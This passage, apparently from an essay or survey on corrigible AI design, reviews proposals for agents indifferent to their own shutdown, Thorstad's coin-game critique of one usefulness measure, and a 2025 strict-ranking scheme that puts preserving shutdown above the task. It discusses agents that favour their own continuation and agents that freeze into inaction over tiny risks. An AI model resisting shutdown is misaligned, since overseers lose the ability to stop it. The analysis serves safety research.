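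Thorstad argues that an agent can lose a lot without scoring lower on this definition of usefulness. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game and 2 in a long one. An ordinary agent always extends the game and gets 2. A perfectly neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5, but both have a usefulness of 1. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average only 50.5. Thorstad compares the definition to the reasoning of someone who refuses to pay taxes because paying leaves them poorer whether or not they go to jail. That reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

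Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the word's ordinary meaning. A defender could add that the design is meant to make the agent ignore the benefits of a longer life. Ignoring them is a real disadvantage if a task requires the agent to keep itself running, and a smaller one if people decide how long it runs. Success in small grids doesn't show that the method would produce the same lack of preference in a large language model.

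*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids trade-offs between safety and the task by ranking the agent's payoffs. Preserving people's ability to shut the agent down comes before the ordinary task. The task matters only among actions that tie on everything ranked above it, so no task, however valuable, can justify interfering with the shutdown button.

But any strict ranking of this kind is sensitive to noise. If an agent estimates that working lowers the chance of a successful shutdown by one in a billion compared with doing nothing, it does nothing. Designers could tell it to ignore differences below 0.1 percentage points, but a thousand steps that each lowered the chance by 0.09 points would reduce it from 100 percent to 10 percent.
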